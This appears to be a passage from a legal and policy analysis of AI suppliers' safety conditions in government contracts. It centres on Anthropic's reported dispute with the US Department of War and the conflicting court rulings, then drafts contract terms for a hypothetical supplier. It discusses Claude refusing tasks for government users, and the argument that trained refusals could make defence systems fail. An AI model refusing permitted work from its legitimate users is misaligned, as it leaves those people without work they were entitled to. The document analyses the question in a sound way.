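Several contract terms that are effective against Calder fail against a U.S. federal agency. An agency can't promise money that Congress hasn't approved, so an open-ended indemnity is generally unenforceable. Federal contracts usually require the supplier to keep working while a dispute is pending, and standard terms for commercial software have long barred suppliers from unilaterally suspending the government's rights. A supplier that sells through another contractor usually has no contract with the government and can sue only that contractor.

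A foreign state has its own immunity. American and English courts will generally hear a claim against it about a commercial contract, but an English court can't grant an injunction against it without its written consent, and American law protects its military property from seizure. Northmere should ask for a written waiver that covers lawsuits, injunctions and the collection of any award, and get a bond from a bank outside that country.

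A state can punish a supplier in ways that no ordinary customer can. Calder could stop buying from Northmere, but it couldn't order other companies to do the same.

### Anthropic's two limits

The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War is the best-documented case of a government rejecting a supplier's safety conditions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated most of the facts as undisputed in its order of 27 August 2026.

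The department used Claude under a looser policy than commercial customers, one that allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The policy's bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare were purely contractual, because Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see how the department used the model. Anthropic also could not update a delivered model the way a software company updates a program. It had to train a new one, which the department and the cloud providers would test before it replaced the old one.

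In the autumn of 2025 the Department of War wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its own AI platform. It told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the bans on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into all of the department's contracts for AI services.

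Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, negotiated by email for three months with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing. He also wrote that AI made kinds of surveillance possible that existing law did not address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

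At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and every other agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. That 1950 law lets the President require companies to give priority to defence contracts. The two threats contradicted each other, since one treated the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

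Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then barred any company doing business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Both still wanted Claude for up to six more months while the department replaced it, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic didn't help. On 4 March, Anthropic received letters designating it a supply chain risk under two statutes.

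The punishment was much larger than the contract. In July 2025 the department had given Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic estimated that the full restrictions would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 alone, at least ten times that amount, and the government offered no evidence against this estimate. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it, and one partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

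### The ruling in California

Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the government's measures on 26 March, and in August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects. She relied mainly on the government's own statements. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael, in his memo justifying the designation, had complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

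She also found that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to answer before the designation. The memo warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. Given notice, the company could easily have explained that it had no way to do so. By the summer the government had abandoned that claim and argued instead that Anthropic might hide a flaw in a future version. But the department controlled when it installed new versions and tested each one first.

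The statute in Judge Lin's case, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. She held that the statute was aimed at hidden attacks, and that a company openly insisting on contract terms was not an adversary. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal power to ban contractors from all commercial dealings with Anthropic.

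The government's conduct after the designation further weakened its case. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. The judge cited news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the department, began using Anthropic's Mythos model in April.

Anthropic won an end to the designation and an injunction against carrying out the unlawful measures. The department may still end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means, and Judge Lin treated its freedom to choose another AI vendor as undisputed. She did not order the department to obey the two limits, because Anthropic had not sued over a breach of them. The case therefore protects a supplier from some kinds of punishment for insisting on a safety condition, but doesn't make the condition easier to enforce.

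The government had appealed the March injunction, and the appeals court paused that case at both sides' request to wait for a decision in Washington. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reports that no further action followed in that case after the final ruling in California.

### The ruling in Washington

Anthropic challenged the other designation separately in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. On 8 April the court refused to suspend it while considering the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with how the department obtained AI during an active military conflict. They accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some lasting harm and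 sped up the case, hearing argument on 19 May.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader. It covers the risk that "any person", not just an adversary, may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulating it, even if Anthropic meant no harm.

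MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's reasoning that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a critical defence system would "fail to engage". He cited tasks that Claude had refused to perform for government users. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that Anthropic had since resolved those problems. The one refusal that the government repeatedly raised in California involved a health agency using the ordinary commercial model.

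The two courts seem to disagree about whether Anthropic had the technical means to enforce its limits, largely because they considered different moments. Judge Lin found that Anthropic could do nothing to a model after delivering it, while Judge Katsas was concerned with what Anthropic could train into a model before delivery. They can both be right, and together the rulings put suppliers in a difficult position. When a model runs on a classified network, a refusal trained into it may be the only technical protection left, but in Washington such a refusal is now a legal ground for excluding the supplier.

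The majority has a point about the effect on a defence system, since a missile battery that doesn't fire is useless whatever the software company's motives. But developers train almost every commercial model to refuse some requests, so on the majority's reading the statute could apply to any of them. A supplier's protection would then depend mainly on the Secretary's judgement. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson objected in her dissent that contractors would now have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

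The majority also disagreed with Judge Lin about retaliation, finding that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI. If that reasoning stands, free speech law protects a supplier that criticises the government but gives little help to one that quietly refuses its terms.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argues that the majority extended a law meant for hostile foreign actors to potentially every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects the full court to agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed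 rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have decided on the request.

For now, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but civilian agencies are in a different position. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, restored Anthropic's products in April after Judge Lin's first injunction, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

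### Who should decide how the military uses a model

The department's best argument is that armed forces have to know their equipment will work. Michael claimed that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told the department to call them when it needed an exception to one of the limits. If that is accurate, it was a poor arrangement, because an officer facing an incoming missile can't wait for a company's permission. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operations.

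There is also a democratic argument against supplier restrictions, since Anthropic's managers are unelected, while voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law. If five suppliers each had their own list of forbidden uses, a commander might need a lawyer to work out which model they were allowed to use to plan a mission. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) criticised the California decision for giving too little weight to this uncertainty, but accepted that a company "may criticize the government and decline its business".

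Anthropic's best argument is that a manufacturer knows what its product can't safely do. An aircraft maker can set a maximum take-off weight without vetoing the air force's missions. If Claude can't reliably tell a soldier from a civilian, it will make the same mistake whether or not the strike is lawful. The law may also lag behind the technology. American intelligence agencies have acknowledged buying commercially available data about Americans, such as phone locations. Terms that allow "all lawful uses" might let them use a capable model to combine millions of these records into detailed profiles of people nobody suspects of anything.

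A department spokesman said in February that the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or for weapons that operate without human involvement (Fox News, *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). If so, the two limits should have restricted little that it wanted to do. The department could still reasonably refuse to let a contractor decide what "mass" means. The statement is also weaker than a contract, because the department could change its position without telling anyone.

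Anthropic's two limits have different justifications. The limit on weapons is mainly about reliability, which the parties can test. The limit on surveillance depends partly on values, and Anthropic said that dropping its limits would contradict its "deeply held values". A contract could treat them separately. For example, Northmere might require a named officer to approve every strike until the model meets an agreed error rate on an agreed set of test scenarios. For surveillance, it might forbid searches of bulk personal data for anyone not named in a warrant. Both terms would reduce disputes during an operation.

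The two cases conflict mainly when the supplier can't leave. The government should have the final say over military operations, and the supplier over whether to sell a product for a use it believes is unsafe. The department could have ended the contract in February and bought another model. Banning other companies from dealing with Anthropic did not make the department's own systems more reliable, and the government eventually conceded that Hegseth had no power to order the ban.

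### Two drafts of the GSA's clause

In March 2026 the GSA drafted a standard clause for buying AI that would have left suppliers with almost no safety conditions to enforce. The clause gave the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system for any lawful government purpose, and it overrode the supplier's commercial terms. If Northmere sold a pensions office a model for summarising claims under this clause, the office could also use it to monitor claimants' private lives, unless a law forbade it. Northmere's usage policy wouldn't apply, and Northmere might be unable to end the licence even after a serious breach, as happened to the patent owner in the *Canon* case.

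The June draft limited the licence to the scope of the contract and added steps for notice and cure. This is a large improvement for suppliers, because a contract that covered only summarising claims would no longer permit monitoring claimants. A supplier would still need a separate right to suspend access in an emergency.

Under the June wording, much of the protection depends on how narrowly the contract describes the work. A contract to "support agency operations" would permit nearly anything, while one to "summarise pension claims for review by a caseworker" would permit very little. Federal contracts for commercial products generally allow changes only by written agreement, so the agency couldn't widen a narrow description on its own.

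Both texts were drafts, so a supplier should check the clause in its own contract and any later amendment before relying on the June version. The June draft didn't cancel Hegseth's order that the Department of War's AI contracts allow any lawful use, so a supplier might be able to negotiate a narrow licence with a civilian agency but not with the military.

### What a supplier can still secure

Northmere's position is strongest before it delivers anything, when it can define the work narrowly and supply a model suited to that work. A small model trained to translate documents would be of little use for guiding weapons, whatever the contract permits. If Northmere trains a model to refuse some tasks, it should list those tasks in the contract and let the ministry test the refusals. Disclosure wouldn't rule out a designation under the majority's reading in Washington, but a department that has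 accepted a refusal in writing would find it harder to call that refusal an unexpected danger. OpenAI's agreement with the Department of War, which keeps OpenAI's own safety systems running in the cloud, suggests that the department will agree to some supplier control.

**Reporting** can't be as detailed as Calder's. A ministry won't send Northmere its prompts, but it might agree to report serious failures to a Northmere employee with a security clearance. It could also have an official outside the project certify each year that every use stayed within the contract. In the United States, a natural choice would be the agency's inspector general, an internal watchdog with access to classified work. Inspectors general are not fully independent, since the President can remove them and dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025. The reports could still help Northmere decide whether to supply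 the next model.

**An orderly exit** gives the government time to replace a system that soldiers may depend on, and assures the supplier that its limits still apply in the meantime. The contract could set a transition of 180 days, the period the department gave its own offices to remove Claude. It should keep the existing safety conditions and fees in force until the last day, and require the ministry to delete the weights and certify the deletion. Amodei's repeated offers to help with a transition also helped Anthropic's case in California, where Judge Lin cited them as a reason to doubt that the company had used its contract to pressure the military.

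American agencies can usually end a contract whenever it suits them, but their suppliers generally can't. Many contracts also give the agency options to extend the term by a year at a time, at prices agreed at the start, without asking the supplier again. A one-year contract with four of these options can therefore bind Northmere for five years. If Northmere wants the right to refuse renewal, it should agree to a short term and allow extensions only with its consent.

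Refusing to renew affects a government that holds a full copy only gradually, because the copy becomes outdated only as foreign armed forces move to newer models. It is a weak deterrent if another supplier will replace Northmere without asking for limits, as Hegseth said many would. It also does little to prevent a hidden breach, because the chance of detection is close to zero when the recipient controls the only evidence.

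The supplier also has to be able to survive the government's response. Before signing, Northmere should estimate what it would lose if the ministry, its contractors and other agencies all stopped buying from it. It should keep its negotiations in writing, since Anthropic's case in California relied heavily on its emails with Michael. A government may also try to stop a supplier from withdrawing, as Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act shows. Northmere can reduce these risks by supplying the ministry from machines that Northmere operates. If the ministry insists on a full copy for its classified network, Northmere should provide one only if it could accept the ministry ignoring every limit in the contract.
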